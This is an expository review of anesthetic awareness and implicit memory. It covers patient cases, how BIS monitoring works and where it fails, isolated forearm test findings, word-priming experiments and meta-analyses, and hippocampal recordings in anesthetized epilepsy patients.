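# Implicit memory and lasting psychological harm after anesthetic awareness

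## Anesthesia, awareness and the kinds of memory

General anesthesia is a drug-induced state meant to produce unconsciousness, amnesia, pain control and immobility. Sometimes it produces only some of these effects, and the patient is conscious during surgery. If the patient can describe the episode later, anesthetists call it awareness with recall. Other patients are conscious for a time but remember nothing, and some retain traces of words spoken during surgery without remembering hearing them.

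Donna Penner, a Canadian, had awareness with recall during an exploratory laparoscopy in Manitoba in 2008, when she was 44. In this operation, a surgeon looks inside the abdomen through small incisions. In the BBC's *Waking up under the surgeon's knife*, she says that she woke, assumed the operation was over, and then heard the surgeon ask for a scalpel. The anesthetic had failed but the paralyzing drug was still working, so she felt the incisions and the instruments moving her organs but could not open her eyes or speak. The ventilator gave her seven breaths a minute while her heart rate climbed to 148, and she felt that she was suffocating. Three times she managed to twitch a foot, and each time someone put a hand on it to still it. The operation lasted about an hour and a half. Afterwards she repeated to the surgeon his remarks about her appendix, and he confirmed that he had made them.

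Penner could describe what had happened to her, and she saw a therapist soon afterwards. A patient who recalls nothing cannot describe the episode, but it may still have changed something in the brain that affects later feelings or behavior. The question is whether this happens and what would count as evidence of it. The same question arises for a brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics, and not only its outputs, at a chosen level of detail. If an operator adjusted such a model to reproduce the effects of a sedative, could distress during that period leave changes that shape the emulation's later states while it reports nothing? For both patient and emulation, being conscious, being distressed, storing a trace and being able to report are separate matters, and we often can't infer much about one from evidence about another.

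### Four aims, several drugs

Anesthetists usually combine drugs because no single one serves all four aims equally well. Propofol, which is injected, and sevoflurane, which is inhaled, cause unconsciousness mainly by strengthening the brain's inhibitory GABA-A receptors, as Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging neural circuits and clinical outcomes*. Opioids such as fentanyl and remifentanil reduce the pain signals reaching the brain. Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, which carry excitatory signals. Neuromuscular blockers provide immobility by paralyzing muscles, without affecting consciousness or pain. They make it easier to insert a breathing tube and position the patient, and anesthetists use them in 62 percent of general anesthetics, according to Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*.

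Amnesia and unconsciousness can occur separately under anesthetics. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, reviews work on etomidate, another injected anesthetic, in mice that lack one subtype of GABA-A receptor. The drug sedated these mice as much as ordinary ones but did not impair their memory. In *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, a British audit of accidental awareness, Pandit, Wang and Andrade report that doses low enough to leave human volunteers awake and able to converse, with short-term memory intact, still prevent later recall.

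Neuromuscular blockers create the danger that Penner faced. A patient who gets too little anesthetic would normally move, and the anesthetist would give more. Paralysis removes that warning. It also lets the anesthetist use a lighter anesthetic than would keep an unparalyzed patient still, and the blocker often outlasts the anesthetic. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) gives the audit's figures for reported awareness as 1 in 8,000 anesthetics with a blocker and 1 in 136,000 without.

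Pulse and blood pressure are poor substitutes for movement as signs of awareness. Berger-Estilita, Absalom and Gelb (2026), in *Making brain monitoring routine*, note that both respond to painkillers, surgical stimulation and drugs that act on the blood vessels, whatever the state of the brain. Thomas and Heinken (2025), in *„Auf einmal merke ich, dass ich wach werde …“*, describe a 36-year-old German patient, herself training as an anesthetist, who woke about an hour into an operation. She could not tell whether it was over and tried to move. The surgeon saw her draw up a leg, and the anesthetist deepened the anesthetic at once. Unlike Penner, whose heart raced, she had shown no change in pulse or blood pressure, even in the stored readings. She remembered waking, had felt no pain, and did not find the episode traumatic. Thomas and Heinken think that with deeper paralysis she probably could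 not have made herself noticed.

### The bispectral index and its limits

A more direct approach is to monitor the brain. The bispectral index (BIS) is a score from 0 to 100 that a device computes from brain waves picked up by electrodes on the forehead. A score near 100 goes with wakefulness, and about 40 to 60 is the usual target for surgery. Part of the computation gives the index its name. The device splits the signal into its component frequencies and, for each pair of frequencies *f*₁ and *f*₂, calculates the bispectrum, which *Evolution of Electroencephalogram Signal Analysis Techniques during Anesthesia* gives as

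*B*(*f*₁, *f*₂) = *X*(*f*₁) × *X*(*f*₂) × *X*\*(*f*₁ + *f*₂)

Here *X*(*f*) stands for the size and phase of the signal at frequency *f*, and the star marks the complex conjugate. Averaged over many stretches of recording, this product is large when the waves at the two frequencies and at their sum keep a steady phase relation. The device combines this average with simpler measures into a single score, using a formula its makers fitted to large amounts of clinical data. The score is therefore a statistical estimate based on earlier patients whose brain waves looked similar, and scores for lighter and deeper sedation overlap considerably.

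Muscle activity distorts the bispectral index (BIS). The muscles of the face and scalp produce high-frequency electrical signals that overlap with those of the brain, and the BIS depends on them to give an "awake" reading. In fully conscious volunteers who had received a neuromuscular blocker, the BIS fell as low as 44, well inside the range for surgery. Newer devices have the same fault. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2025), in *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block*, replayed EEG recordings from people who were awake and paralyzed into a monitor called Conox. Its consciousness score dropped below 60, the level that supposedly indicates anesthesia, in 15 of 19 trials.

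Halder and colleagues tested whether any measure of brain waves can still detect awareness in a paralyzed person. They recorded six volunteers awake, awake but paralyzed, and sedated with propofol while paralyzed. They trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary wakefulness from paralyzed sedation, then tested it on the recordings of paralyzed wakefulness. Using Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how varied a signal is, the classifier labeled all of these recordings unaware. Using the strength of alpha waves, a slower rhythm largely free of muscle signals, it mislabeled only 7 percent. This result is encouraging, but six people are too few to settle the question, and alpha waves respond differently to different anesthetics.

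Ketamine can cause the opposite error. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (2026) reports that it can raise the BIS while anesthesia deepens. One trial found that monitoring helped prevent awareness in high-risk patients, but later trials did not consistently repeat that result. Berger-Estilita and colleagues still want brain monitoring in every operation, mainly because it helps anesthetists adjust the dose, but they warn against treating it as a detector of consciousness. A BIS under 60 is weak evidence that a paralyzed patient is not awake.

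### Responding without remembering

People who are dreaming are conscious but unaware of their surroundings. Sanders, Tononi and colleagues (2012) use the term connected consciousness for experience of the surroundings during anesthesia. They argue that a key goal of anesthesia is to prevent it, either by making the patient unconscious or by keeping a patient who is still conscious from experiencing the operating room. Awareness with recall requires connected consciousness, and the patient must also remember the experience and be able to report it.

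The isolated forearm test is used to check for connected consciousness as it happens. Before giving the neuromuscular blocker, the anesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm so that the drug cannot reach the hand. Someone then asks the patient to squeeze with that hand.

An international team used the test on 338 patients aged 18 to 40, after the breathing tube went in and before surgery began. Eleven percent responded, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). Nearly half of those who responded also signaled that they were in pain. Nobody remembered the commands afterwards, though one participant recalled the surgery. Researchers who interview patients after their operations typically find awareness with recall in one or two per thousand. The 11 percent figure applies to young adults at a particularly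 stimulating moment, and the risk was lower when the anesthetic ran continuously until the tube was in. The rate was higher in pooled results from 22 studies, where 393 of 1,131 patients responded at some point. Those studies vary a great deal, many used deliberately light anesthesia, and Kordas notes that their quality was generally low, so they are a poor guide to how often patients in general are conscious during surgery.

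Pandit does not treat a squeeze as proof of consciousness. He observes that patients in these studies rarely move the free hand on their own to raise the alarm, even during surgery. Unparalyzed patients under similarly light anesthesia may move when the surgeon cuts, but in two studies with a total of 300 patients, none moved on command. Pandit suggests that paralysis itself arouses the brain, because the brain sends out signals to move and gets no feedback that anything moved. Yet some patients have followed complex conditional commands, and a patient who squeezes twice to report pain has understood a sentence and applied it to their own condition, which takes much more than a reflex. If Pandit is right about paralysis, the test may overstate connected consciousness in patients who get no blocker, but those patients can still move.

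### Kinds of memory

Explicit memory is what a person can consciously recollect and report. Implicit memory is a change in later thought, feeling or behavior caused by a past event that the person does not recollect. It covers several processes, three of which matter for surgery.

Priming is a form of implicit memory in which earlier exposure to an item makes it easier to produce or recognize. A patient who heard "tractor" under anesthesia may offer that word when asked for one beginning with "tra", and believe it is a guess. Fear conditioning means learning to fear a cue or place that was paired with something painful or threatening. A rat that was shocked after hearing a tone freezes when it hears the tone again, and a patient might in principle come to dread the smell of an operating room without knowing why. In stress sensitization, a severe stressor lastingly increases the response to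 new stressors, even when nothing reminds the person of the original event. Someone might react unusually strongly to a car accident years later, and neither they nor their doctor would have reason to connect the reaction with an operation.

Neuroscientists usually tie these processes to different parts of the brain:

- **Explicit memory:** the hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, together with the cortex around it.
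- **Priming:** the areas of cortex that process the item itself, such as those for sound and language. People with damage to the hippocampus often show normal priming.
- **Fear conditioning:** the amygdala, a small structure next to the hippocampus. The hippocampus usually contributes when the feared thing is a place.
- **Stress sensitization:** the amygdala again, and the hypothalamus, which controls the release of stress hormones.

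Linassi, Obert and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Memory and Anesthesia*, attribute all implicit memory to the amygdala, which fits fear conditioning better than priming. A drug might suppress the system behind priming but spare the one behind fear conditioning, so a patient who shows no priming could still have learned to fear something. Anesthesia researchers have mostly tested memory for words. Pandit and colleagues accept that implicit memory can form under general anesthesia, but say nobody knows whether it harms patients.

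The best-known lasting harm is post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a diagnosis that requires re-experiencing, avoidance and related symptoms after a traumatic event. After awareness, a patient may have flashbacks with the sounds and smells of the operating room, avoid hospitals and doctors, and stay anxious and on guard. The flashbacks usually draw on explicit memory. Extreme fear can change how the brain stores an event, leaving a memory full of sensory detail that the person cannot easily control. PTSD therefore differs from a fear whose origin the patient cannot remember, although the two could occur together.

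### Six possible cases

The table classifies events by whether the patient had connected consciousness at the time and by what traces of the event remain afterward. The traces assumed in the examples in the middle and right-hand cells of the top row are hypothetical.

| | Explicit memory | Implicit trace only | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conscious at the time** | Penner, who could repeat the surgeon's remarks | A patient squeezes a hand on command, recalls nothing, and later fears the smell of an operating room | A patient squeezes a hand on command, and the episode changes nothing afterwards |
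| **Not conscious at the time** | An apparent memory only: a patient believes that voices from the recovery room came from the operation | A patient hears "tractor" while unconscious and later offers it as a guess | An uneventful anesthetic |

The lower left cell contains mistakes about what happened or when. People reconstruct events when they remember them, and they can remember an experience but not when it took place. In an American registry of awareness reports, a third of the patients whose medical notes researchers examined had not received general anesthesia. Pandit and colleagues nonetheless think that a spontaneous report of awareness is unlikely to be entirely invented, since few patients know enough about surgery to make up the sensory detail.

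Any case in the top row may or may not involve distress. In about half of the cases in the British audit, patients described the experience in neutral terms, and the German trainee was more puzzled than frightened. Forgetting an episode doesn't show that it was mild, because many of the patients who squeezed a hand also signaled pain.

Interviews after surgery can find only the cases in the left-hand column. A conscious episode that leaves no trace can be detected only while it lasts, and no hospital uses the forearm test routinely. The two middle cells are hard to tell apart because a patient who offers "tractor" gives the same answer whether or not they consciously heard the word. Distinguishing them requires testing the same patient for consciousness during the operation and for memory after it. The right-hand column is also uncertain, because "no trace" can only mean that no test found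 one. A word test would miss a learned fear, and stress sensitization might not show until the patient experienced another severe stressor.

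## Memory for words played during surgery

Most of the evidence on implicit memory under anesthesia comes from experiments in which researchers play words to patients during surgery and test them after they wake. The idea grew out of the finding that priming often survives in people with amnesia. In *Implicit and Explicit Memory following Surgical Anesthesia*, Kihlstrom, Schacter and colleagues (1990) saw that this finding offered a new way to study surgical patients.

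### How the experiments work

Iselin-Chaves, Willems and colleagues (2005), in *Investigation of Implicit Memory during Isoflurane Anesthesia for Elective Surgery*, ran a typical experiment on 48 patients having planned operations in Geneva. They divided 60 six-letter French words, no two of which began with the same three letters, into three sets of 20. Each patient heard two of the sets through closed headphones, starting once they no longer opened their eyes on command. A computer played the words in random order, repeating each one 25 times before going on to the next, which took 70 minutes. The set a patient didn't hear supplied the control words, and the researchers rotated the sets so that a word some patients heard was a control word for others.

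Control words are necessary because people sometimes give the right answer by chance. A patient asked to complete "mot" as a six-letter word may answer "motard" (a motorcyclist) without having heard it during the operation. Researchers use the control words to estimate how often this happens, and patients show memory only if they produce the played words more often than that.

On average 29 hours after the words were played, an investigator asked the patients whether they remembered anything from the operation, and none did. The patients then heard the first three letters of each word, through headphones so that the investigator could not hear them, and had 30 seconds to complete each word. They produced 15 percent of the played words and 12 percent of the control words. With 40 played words, that is roughly one extra word per patient. The difference was statistically significant but too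 small to detect in a single patient.

These effects are so small that a tester who knows the right answers could easily create one by accident. *Perception of auditory stimuli during general anesthesia* (Fu, Sleurink and colleagues, 2021) therefore reviewed only randomized trials in which no patient, staff member or tester knew which recording a patient had heard.

Word-stem completion, in which patients complete a word from its first letters, depends mainly on the word's form. Other tests, such as category generation, depend more on meaning. In category generation, patients hear members of a category during surgery and afterwards name whatever members come to mind. In a 2001 trial that Fu and colleagues reviewed, Russell and Wang played names of fruits to 20 women and names of vegetables to 20 others, so each group served as the other's control. They found no sign of memory for the words.

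In free association, the tester gives a cue and the patient replies with whatever it brings to mind. *Touching the unconscious in the unconscious* (Hansen, 2024) recounts the best-known example, from Agnes Kaiser's study of how the anesthetized brain responds to sound. Of 30 patients having heart surgery, 20 heard a tape after the surgeons had opened the breastbone. It told the story of *Robinson Crusoe* and suggested that the patients would remember Robinson Crusoe when someone asked about the word "Friday", which is also the name of Crusoe's companion. The other ten heard no tape. Three to five days later, an interviewer asked all 30 what they associated with Friday.

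None of the patients recalled anything from the operation. But five of the ten anesthetized with fentanyl and flunitrazepam associated "Friday" with Robinson Crusoe, compared with one of the ten given fentanyl and isoflurane and none of the controls. Most people connect Friday with the weekend, so one mention of Crusoe is stronger evidence of memory than one completed word stem. Still, the groups were very small, and the high rate under flunitrazepam may mean that those patients were only lightly anesthetized.

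### Separating recollection from automatic influence

A patient who completes the stem "mot" with "motard" might dimly recollect the word, or it might simply have come to mind. The psychologist Larry Jacoby devised the process dissociation procedure in 1991 to separate these possibilities, and Iselin-Chaves and colleagues used it in their experiment. Each person completes two sets of word stems, with opposite instructions for each set.

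Under the inclusion instruction, the patient uses the stem as a clue to recall a word from the recording, or gives the first word that comes to mind if that fails. Under the exclusion instruction, the patient again tries to recall the word but must answer with a different one. Conscious recollection helps the patient give the played word in the inclusion test and avoid it in the exclusion test. An automatic influence makes the patient more likely to give the played word in both tests.

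Let *C* be the probability that the patient consciously recollects a played word, and *A* the probability that it comes to mind automatically. In the inclusion test, the patient produces the word either by recollecting it or, when recollection fails, because it comes to mind anyway:

*I* = *C* + *A*(1 − *C*)

In the exclusion test, the patient produces the word only when it comes to mind and they do not recognize it as one to avoid:

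*E* = *A*(1 − *C*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *C* = *I* − *E*, and rearranging the second gives *A* = *E*/(1 − *C*).

In an invented example, patients produce played words for 36 percent of stems in the inclusion test and 34 percent in the exclusion test, and they produce control words 28 percent of the time. Then *C* = 0.36 − 0.34 = 0.02, so they recollect almost nothing, and *A* = 0.34/0.98, or about 0.35. *A* includes lucky guesses, so priming is estimated by subtracting the control rate of 0.28, which gives 0.07.

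These equations assume that recollection and automatic influence are independent, meaning that a word is just as likely to come to mind automatically whether or not the patient also recollects it. This may well be false, since a word that made a strong impression could be more likely both to be recollected and to come to mind automatically. The assumption matters little for patients who recollect almost nothing, because *A* must lie between *E* and *I* however the two processes are related. In the example, *A* must be between 0.34 and 0.36.

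The independence assumption matters much more for people who were awake. Iselin-Chaves and colleagues gave the same test to 24 volunteers who had listened to the words without anesthetic. The volunteers scored 0.49 for inclusion and 0.15 for exclusion, which gave a *C* of 0.35 and an *A* of 0.22, against a control rate of 0.14. The matched patients had an *A* of 0.17, against a control rate of 0.12. The researchers concluded that implicit memory was about as strong under anesthesia as without it. But without the independence assumption, the volunteers' *A* could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.49, so this comparison is much less secure than the finding that the patients showed some priming.

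The procedure also relies on people following the instructions in the same way. In two earlier studies, one of emergency cesareans and one of light propofol anesthesia before surgery began, patients avoided played words in the exclusion test more often than chance would predict, although they said they recalled none of them. The researchers called this "unconscious controlled memory". Iselin-Chaves and colleagues doubt this and suggest that the patients may have been overcautious and rejected any word that came to mind too easily, which would make an automatic influence look like recollection.

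Even when the method works, *C* measures recollection at the time of the test, not consciousness during the operation. A patient who was awake for five minutes, heard "motard" and then lost all recollection of it would have the same scores as one who was unconscious throughout.

### What three meta-analyses found

Individual experiments have given contradictory results for decades. Kihlstrom and Schacter's team found signs of implicit memory in a 1990 study of 25 patients, but none in a 1992 study of another 25, who were anesthetized with sufentanil and nitrous oxide. Researchers have looked for a pattern in the results in three meta-analyses.

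Merikle and Daneman (1996), in *Memory for Unconsciously Perceived Events*, combined 44 studies with 2,517 patients. They expressed each result as a correlation, where 0 means that playing the words made no difference. They separated indirect tests, such as word-stem completion, from direct ones, in which patients had to pick out the words they had heard, guessing if necessary. The averages depended strongly on how soon after surgery the test took place:

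| Time after surgery | All tests | Indirect tests | Direct tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12 hours | 0.23 (12 studies) | 0.22 (11 studies) | 0.24 (1 study) |
| 12 to 36 hours | 0.10 (10 studies) | 0.02 (6 studies) | 0.15 (5 studies) |
| Over 36 hours | 0.06 (7 studies) | 0.06 (7 studies) | −0.03 (2 studies) |

Merikle and Daneman concluded that patients remember specific words, but that the evidence disappears after 36 hours. For indirect tests alone, only the results from the first 12 hours were statistically significant. A correlation of 0.22 is modest and means that hearing the words accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in scores.

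The 36-hour limit may not apply to all surgery. Merikle and Daneman left out heart operations because anesthesia for them was usually lighter, and several studies of heart patients found memory after more than 36 hours. The Crusoe patients answered after three to five days. Fu and colleagues reviewed a 1998 study that tested 25 heart patients three to six days after surgery, and 23 did better on word pairs they had heard during the operation than on other pairs. Merikle and Daneman suspect that traces can last longer than their figures suggest. The recovery room has sounds and smells similar to those of the operating room, and patients tested there still have some of the drugs in their blood, which could make retrieval easier. Lists of common words also have no personal meaning for the patient, unlike the alarming remark in the crisis that Levinson staged during surgery in 1965.

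The review by Linassi and colleagues was larger, with 61 studies and 3,906 patients. They divided the patients into 119 cohorts, each of which had received the same treatment within a study. The original researchers had reported implicit memory in 43 of these cohorts, or 36 percent. The review only counted cohorts and did not average the sizes of the effects.

Forty-three of the 119 cohorts, or 36 percent, were positive, but this doesn't mean that 36 percent of patients form implicit memories. A cohort can count as positive because many patients each produced slightly more of the played words, or because a few gave a striking answer. In three of the positive studies in Fu and colleagues' review, the result came from 1 patient in 40, 3 in 54 and 8 in 127. A negative cohort may have been too small to reveal a weak effect. If nobody ever formed an implicit memory and researchers tested every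 cohort at the usual 5 percent level, about six of the 119 would still come out positive by chance. The actual count is far higher, which supports the existence of the phenomenon but doesn't show how common it is.

Linassi and colleagues also found implicit memory in 42 of 103 cohorts under general anesthesia but in only 1 of 16 under deep sedation, where patients did not respond to shaking but breathed on their own. They suggest that deep sedation protects better against implicit memory. However, one more positive sedation cohort would have doubled that group's rate. The two groups also differed in other ways. Researchers played the words during surgical stimulation in 88 percent of the general anesthesia cohorts but in only a quarter of the sedation cohorts. None of the sedated patients received a neuromuscular blocker, and few received opioids.

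Fu and colleagues applied stricter criteria and included 53 randomized trials with 4,200 patients. Seventeen of the trials used a priming or learning test, and seven of these found evidence of implicit memory. Results varied widely by type of test. All four trials that used associations with a story were positive, compared with one of three using word stems, one of three using word pairs, one of four using facts and invented names, and none of the four using category generation.

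Some psychologists hold that adequate anesthesia prevents priming for a word's meaning but not for its form. The failures with category generation fit this view, but the successes with stories do not. Scientific American also describes recordings from single neurons that suggest the anesthetized brain still distinguishes words by meaning. The story trials are weak evidence, though. Three of them had 1, 3 and 8 positive patients. In the fourth, the effect appeared among patients given intermittent opioids and nitrous oxide, and some patients explicitly recalled their operations.

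The reviewers also disagree about which results count as implicit memory. Fu and colleagues treat above-chance performance on a recognition test as possible explicit memory, although patients were mostly unsure of their choices. If a patient picks the right word but sincerely believes it was a guess, it is more natural to call that implicit memory. Four of the ten trials with recognition tests found above-chance performance, so classifying it as implicit would raise the number of trials with implicit memory.

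### Unconscious patients or brief light moments

The depth of anesthesia varies during an operation. A patient might regain consciousness for a minute, hear a few words and forget the episode, yet still show priming for those words. Priming would then show that some patients are briefly conscious rather than that the brain stores words while unconscious. Researchers have mainly tried to distinguish these possibilities by recording the bispectral index (BIS) while the words play.

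Lubke, Kerssens and colleagues (1999), in *Dependence of Explicit and Implicit Memory on Hypnotic State in Trauma Patients*, played words to 96 injured patients during emergency surgery. The patients' BIS scores ranged from 21 to 96. According to Iselin-Chaves and colleagues, the chance of memory fell as anesthesia deepened. At scores between 40 and 60, the usual target for surgery, patients showed implicit but not explicit memory. Below 40, neither was statistically significant. However, BIS scores explained only a small part of the differences in memory.

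In Geneva, where anesthesia was steadier, *A* was 0.18 for words played at a BIS of 61 to 80, 0.17 at 41 to 60 and 0.14 at 21 to 40. The average control rate was 0.12. The researchers found significant priming in the two lighter ranges but not in the deepest. However, only about 11 of each patient's 40 words fell in the deepest range, and 0.14 is close to 0.17, so the study is weak evidence that priming stops abruptly at a BIS of 40. Iselin-Chaves and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot rule out brief periods of lighter anesthesia. They recorded the BIS every 15 seconds and averaged it over the roughly 90 seconds that each word took, so they could have missed a short change.

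Deeprose, Andrade and colleagues found word-stem priming in two studies of patients under propofol, with median BIS scores of 42 and 40. The first study compared words played before and during surgery, at a similar depth of anesthesia, and found priming only for those played during surgery. They think that stress hormones released by surgery strengthen memory through the amygdala. An incision might also briefly rouse a patient, which would give the same result. To check for this, the second study included a separate analysis of patients whose BIS stayed below 60 while the words were playing, and still found priming. Surgical stimulation cannot be essential, because 91 percent of the words in the Geneva study were played before the first incision.

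A more recent trial supports the same conclusion. In *Propofol and sevoflurane affect intra-operative memory formation of words differently*, Orena, Landucci and colleagues (2021) tested 75 patients in Milan, none of whom had a BIS above 60 or recalled anything. Some heard concrete words, some abstract words, and some no words. Only concrete words produced priming among the 43 patients given propofol, and only abstract words did among the 32 given sevoflurane. Orena and colleagues attribute this to the drugs acting on different parts of the brain, which process different kinds of words. If they are right, an experiment could miss a real memory trace by using the wrong kind of words for the drug.

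That explanation needs testing in a larger trial. The 75 patients were split into six groups of about a dozen each, and the significant differences between played and control words had *p*-values between 0.018 and 0.027. *Memory Priming in General Anesthesia*, the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, includes the hypothesis that the two drugs would affect the two kinds of words differently, but does not specify the direction. It also lists 102 participants, 27 more than the published results cover.

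Other evidence favors the view that implicit memory forms during moments of light anesthesia. In 2005, Kerssens and colleagues kept the BIS under close control during propofol or isoflurane anesthesia and found no priming. They suggested that a constant depth prevents it. Several teams, including the Crusoe study's, measured the auditory cortex's electrical response to sounds. They found implicit memory only in patients whose response was well preserved, which indicates light anesthesia. Linassi and colleagues' review found implicit memory in 10 of 17 cohorts of seriously ill patients, compared with 23 of 79 cohorts of healthier patients. Seriously ill patients often receive lighter anesthesia because their hearts cannot tolerate more. But when the reviewers used the drugs and doses to classify anesthetics as light or deep, they found no difference in implicit memory between the two groups.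 They admit that this classification was subjective.

Merikle and Daneman considered light moments a remote possibility. They argued that many thousands of patients report no awareness during surgery, so it is reasonable to assume that they were unconscious throughout. The isolated forearm test undermines this argument, because patients who respond to commands during anesthesia usually forget them. A BIS below 60 is not conclusive evidence of unconsciousness either, because BIS fell so low in the volunteers who were awake but paralyzed.

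A better experiment would use the forearm test while the words were playing, then compare priming between patients who responded to the test and those who did not. Millar and Watkinson included the forearm test in a word-recognition study in 1983. Fu and colleagues report that hand movements did not differ significantly between the groups, but this does not show whether the patients who moved were the ones who later recognized words. There is fairly good evidence that priming can occur at depths of anesthesia that anesthetists consider adequate, but it is not yet known whether it occurs in people who are experiencing nothing.

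### What benzodiazepines change

Benzodiazepines are sedatives that also impair memory, and anesthetists sometimes give one, often midazolam, to calm a patient before an operation. None of the trials in which Fu and colleagues found evidence of implicit memory had given patients a benzodiazepine beforehand. Two Dutch studies also suggest that midazolam may prevent this kind of memory. In 1992, Jelicic and colleagues played statements of fact and invented names to 43 patients under an opioid and nitrous oxide, and found clear signs of memory, with a correlation of 0.48. Three years later, some of the same researchers repeated the experiment on 83 patients with the same type of anesthetic but gave them midazolam first, and found a correlation of −0.08.

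Linassi and colleagues found a similar pattern across studies. Under general anesthesia, the odds of implicit memory in cohorts that had received a benzodiazepine beforehand were about a third of those in other cohorts (odds ratio 0.35), which was borderline statistically significant. When they included the deep sedation cohorts, the odds ratio rose to 0.47 and was no longer significant. These comparisons are between studies that differed in many other ways. In 1993, Westmoreland and colleagues randomly assigned 48 patients to midazolam or saline, but neither group showed any implicit memory, so the trial could not show whether midazolam prevents it. The Crusoe patients who did best had received flunitrazepam, itself a benzodiazepine, as part of their anesthetic.

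Even a well-established effect would not show whether the patients were conscious. A benzodiazepine might prevent priming by deepening the anesthesia, so that the patient never hears the words, or by stopping the brain from storing words that the patient does hear. In the second case, the patient would still be conscious but would keep no trace of the words.

### Suggestions and music

If patients can take in words during surgery, encouraging words might help them recover. Researchers have tested this by playing therapeutic suggestions, such as that the patient will feel comfortable afterwards. Across 14 studies with 1,092 patients, Merikle and Daneman found that suggestions made almost no difference to how long patients stayed in the hospital. In four studies with 234 patients, those who heard suggestions gave themselves less morphine, but Merikle and Daneman warned that ten more studies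 with no effect would make this result statistically insignificant.

Fu and colleagues' later review did not confirm it. They expressed differences in standard deviations, where −0.2 is a small benefit and −0.8 a large one. Suggestions changed pain by 0.03 in four trials and the need for opioids by −0.12 in five, neither distinguishable from zero. Three trials found less nausea and vomiting. Attempts to change habits have also had mixed results. In one trial, more patients stopped or cut down smoking after hearing a message about it under anesthesia. In a larger trial of 363 patients, 8 percent had stopped after six months, about as many as would have stopped without the message.

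Nowak and colleagues reported a different result in a multicenter trial published in the *BMJ* in 2020, too late for Fu and colleagues' search. According to Hansen, patients who were played suggestions under adequately deep anesthesia had less pain, nausea and vomiting afterwards and needed less opioid medication. Hansen, who advocates talking to unconscious patients in this way, argues that the benefits were too large to have come from a few patients who were awake, so a considerable proportion must have perceived the words.

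The recording in Nowak and colleagues' trial also contained background music, while the control patients heard a blank tape, so the music alone may explain the benefit. In Fu and colleagues' review, music reduced pain a day after surgery by 0.84 standard deviations and the need for opioids by 0.29, although the pain figure comes from only three trials with 226 patients. The trial is therefore good evidence that the recording helped, but weaker evidence that patients understood what the voice was saying.

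Music could also benefit patients without involving memory. Fu and colleagues suggest that it may dampen the body's stress response during the operation. A patient whose stress hormones rose less might have less pain the next day without having stored any memory of the music. Some of the patients may also have been conscious. In one of the trials that contributed to the results on pain, 9 of the 15 patients who had music during a knee replacement said afterwards that they had been aware of it.

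Fu and colleagues doubt that implicit memory often does harm. They reason that it is fairly common, so if it were harmful, far more patients would be distressed after surgery. But their figure of 41 percent is the proportion of trials that found implicit memory, not the proportion of patients who had it, and in some of those trials only a handful of patients showed any sign of memory. The trials also used harmless material, such as fruit names and a story about a desert island. Even if patients showed no distress after hearing it, we could infer little about how pain or a frightening remark affects someone who cannot remember it.

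## Learning in the anesthetized brain

Priming experiments test patients after surgery, so they can't show what happened in the brain while the words were playing. Recordings made during anesthesia can. Scientists and journalists have described some of the results as "learning", but that word can stand for four different claims:

- The anesthetized brain processes a stimulus, so its activity differs between, say, a noun and a verb.
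- Its response to the stimulus changes over the following minutes.
- The change is still there after the drug has worn off.
- The change later affects what the person thinks, feels or does.

Evidence for one of these claims often does not support the next. A neuron may respond less and less to a repeated sound and recover soon after the sound stops, which is a change over minutes but not a memory. Priming in surgical patients is evidence that something lasted long enough to affect later behavior, but we can learn little from it about where in the brain that was.

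### Tones and stories in the hippocampus

The most detailed recordings come from epilepsy surgery in Houston. Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues described five patients with drug-resistant epilepsy in a 2025 preprint, *Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus*. *Nature* published the study in 2026, expanded to seven patients, as *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus*, with the referees' reports and the authors' replies. An *Author Correction* (2026) followed on September 1. The preprint and the replies give slightly different figures, and the corrected article takes precedence over both.

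The patients were having the front part of a temporal lobe removed, including the hippocampus. The surgeons took out the outer cortex first, then paused for up to 30 minutes and lowered a Neuropixels probe, a needle 70 micrometers wide with 384 recording channels that can pick up individual neurons, into the exposed hippocampus. Propofol was the main anesthetic, and the anesthetist adjusted the dose to keep the bispectral index (BIS) between 45 and 60. In the recovery unit or the next day, the team asked the first five patients about the operation, and none remembered anything.

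Three patients heard a series of short tones, one to three seconds apart. One tone made up 80 percent of the series and a second, the "oddball", made up 20 percent. For two of the patients, the team swapped the tones halfway through, so the rare one became the common one. Without the swap, a neuron that fires more for high tones could be mistaken for one that detects unusual tones.

The probes picked up 172 units in the three patients. Each unit was a single neuron or a few neurons whose signals the software could not separate. Of these units, 122 (71 percent) changed their firing after a tone. That share fell to 28.5 percent when the team applied a much stricter statistical threshold at a referee's request. The two patients who heard the swapped tones contributed 150 units, and about a quarter of these responded differently to odd and common tones.

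The team then trained a classifier to identify each tone from the firing of all of a patient's units, where guessing would be right half the time. It distinguished the high tone from the low one with a median accuracy of about 65 percent. It was much worse at distinguishing odd tones from common ones, with accuracies of 52 to 56 percent in the preprint and from chance to 53 percent in the revised text. In one of the two patients, it did no better than chance over the whole session. Accuracy reached 62 percent with slower electrical signals from the same probes.

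The researchers inferred learning from a change over about ten minutes. They compared the first and second halves of each block of 150 tones. In both patients, the classifier detected odd tones more accurately in the second half, while its accuracy for pitch fell. The firing pattern for odd tones also moved gradually away from the pattern for common ones.

Four patients, one of whom had also heard the tones, listened to speech, including autobiographical stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, while the probes recorded 375 units. To test whether neurons responded to meaning, the team represented each word as a list of 300 numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "cat". They fitted a model to predict each unit's firing from these numbers and tested it on words they had left out of the fitting. In the first two patients, the predicted and actual firing rates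 had an average correlation of 0.46. Some of this correlation could come from the sound of recurring common words, so the team repeated the analysis without repeated words. The correlation fell to 0.17, but the predictions were still better than chance for 84 percent of the units they could test.

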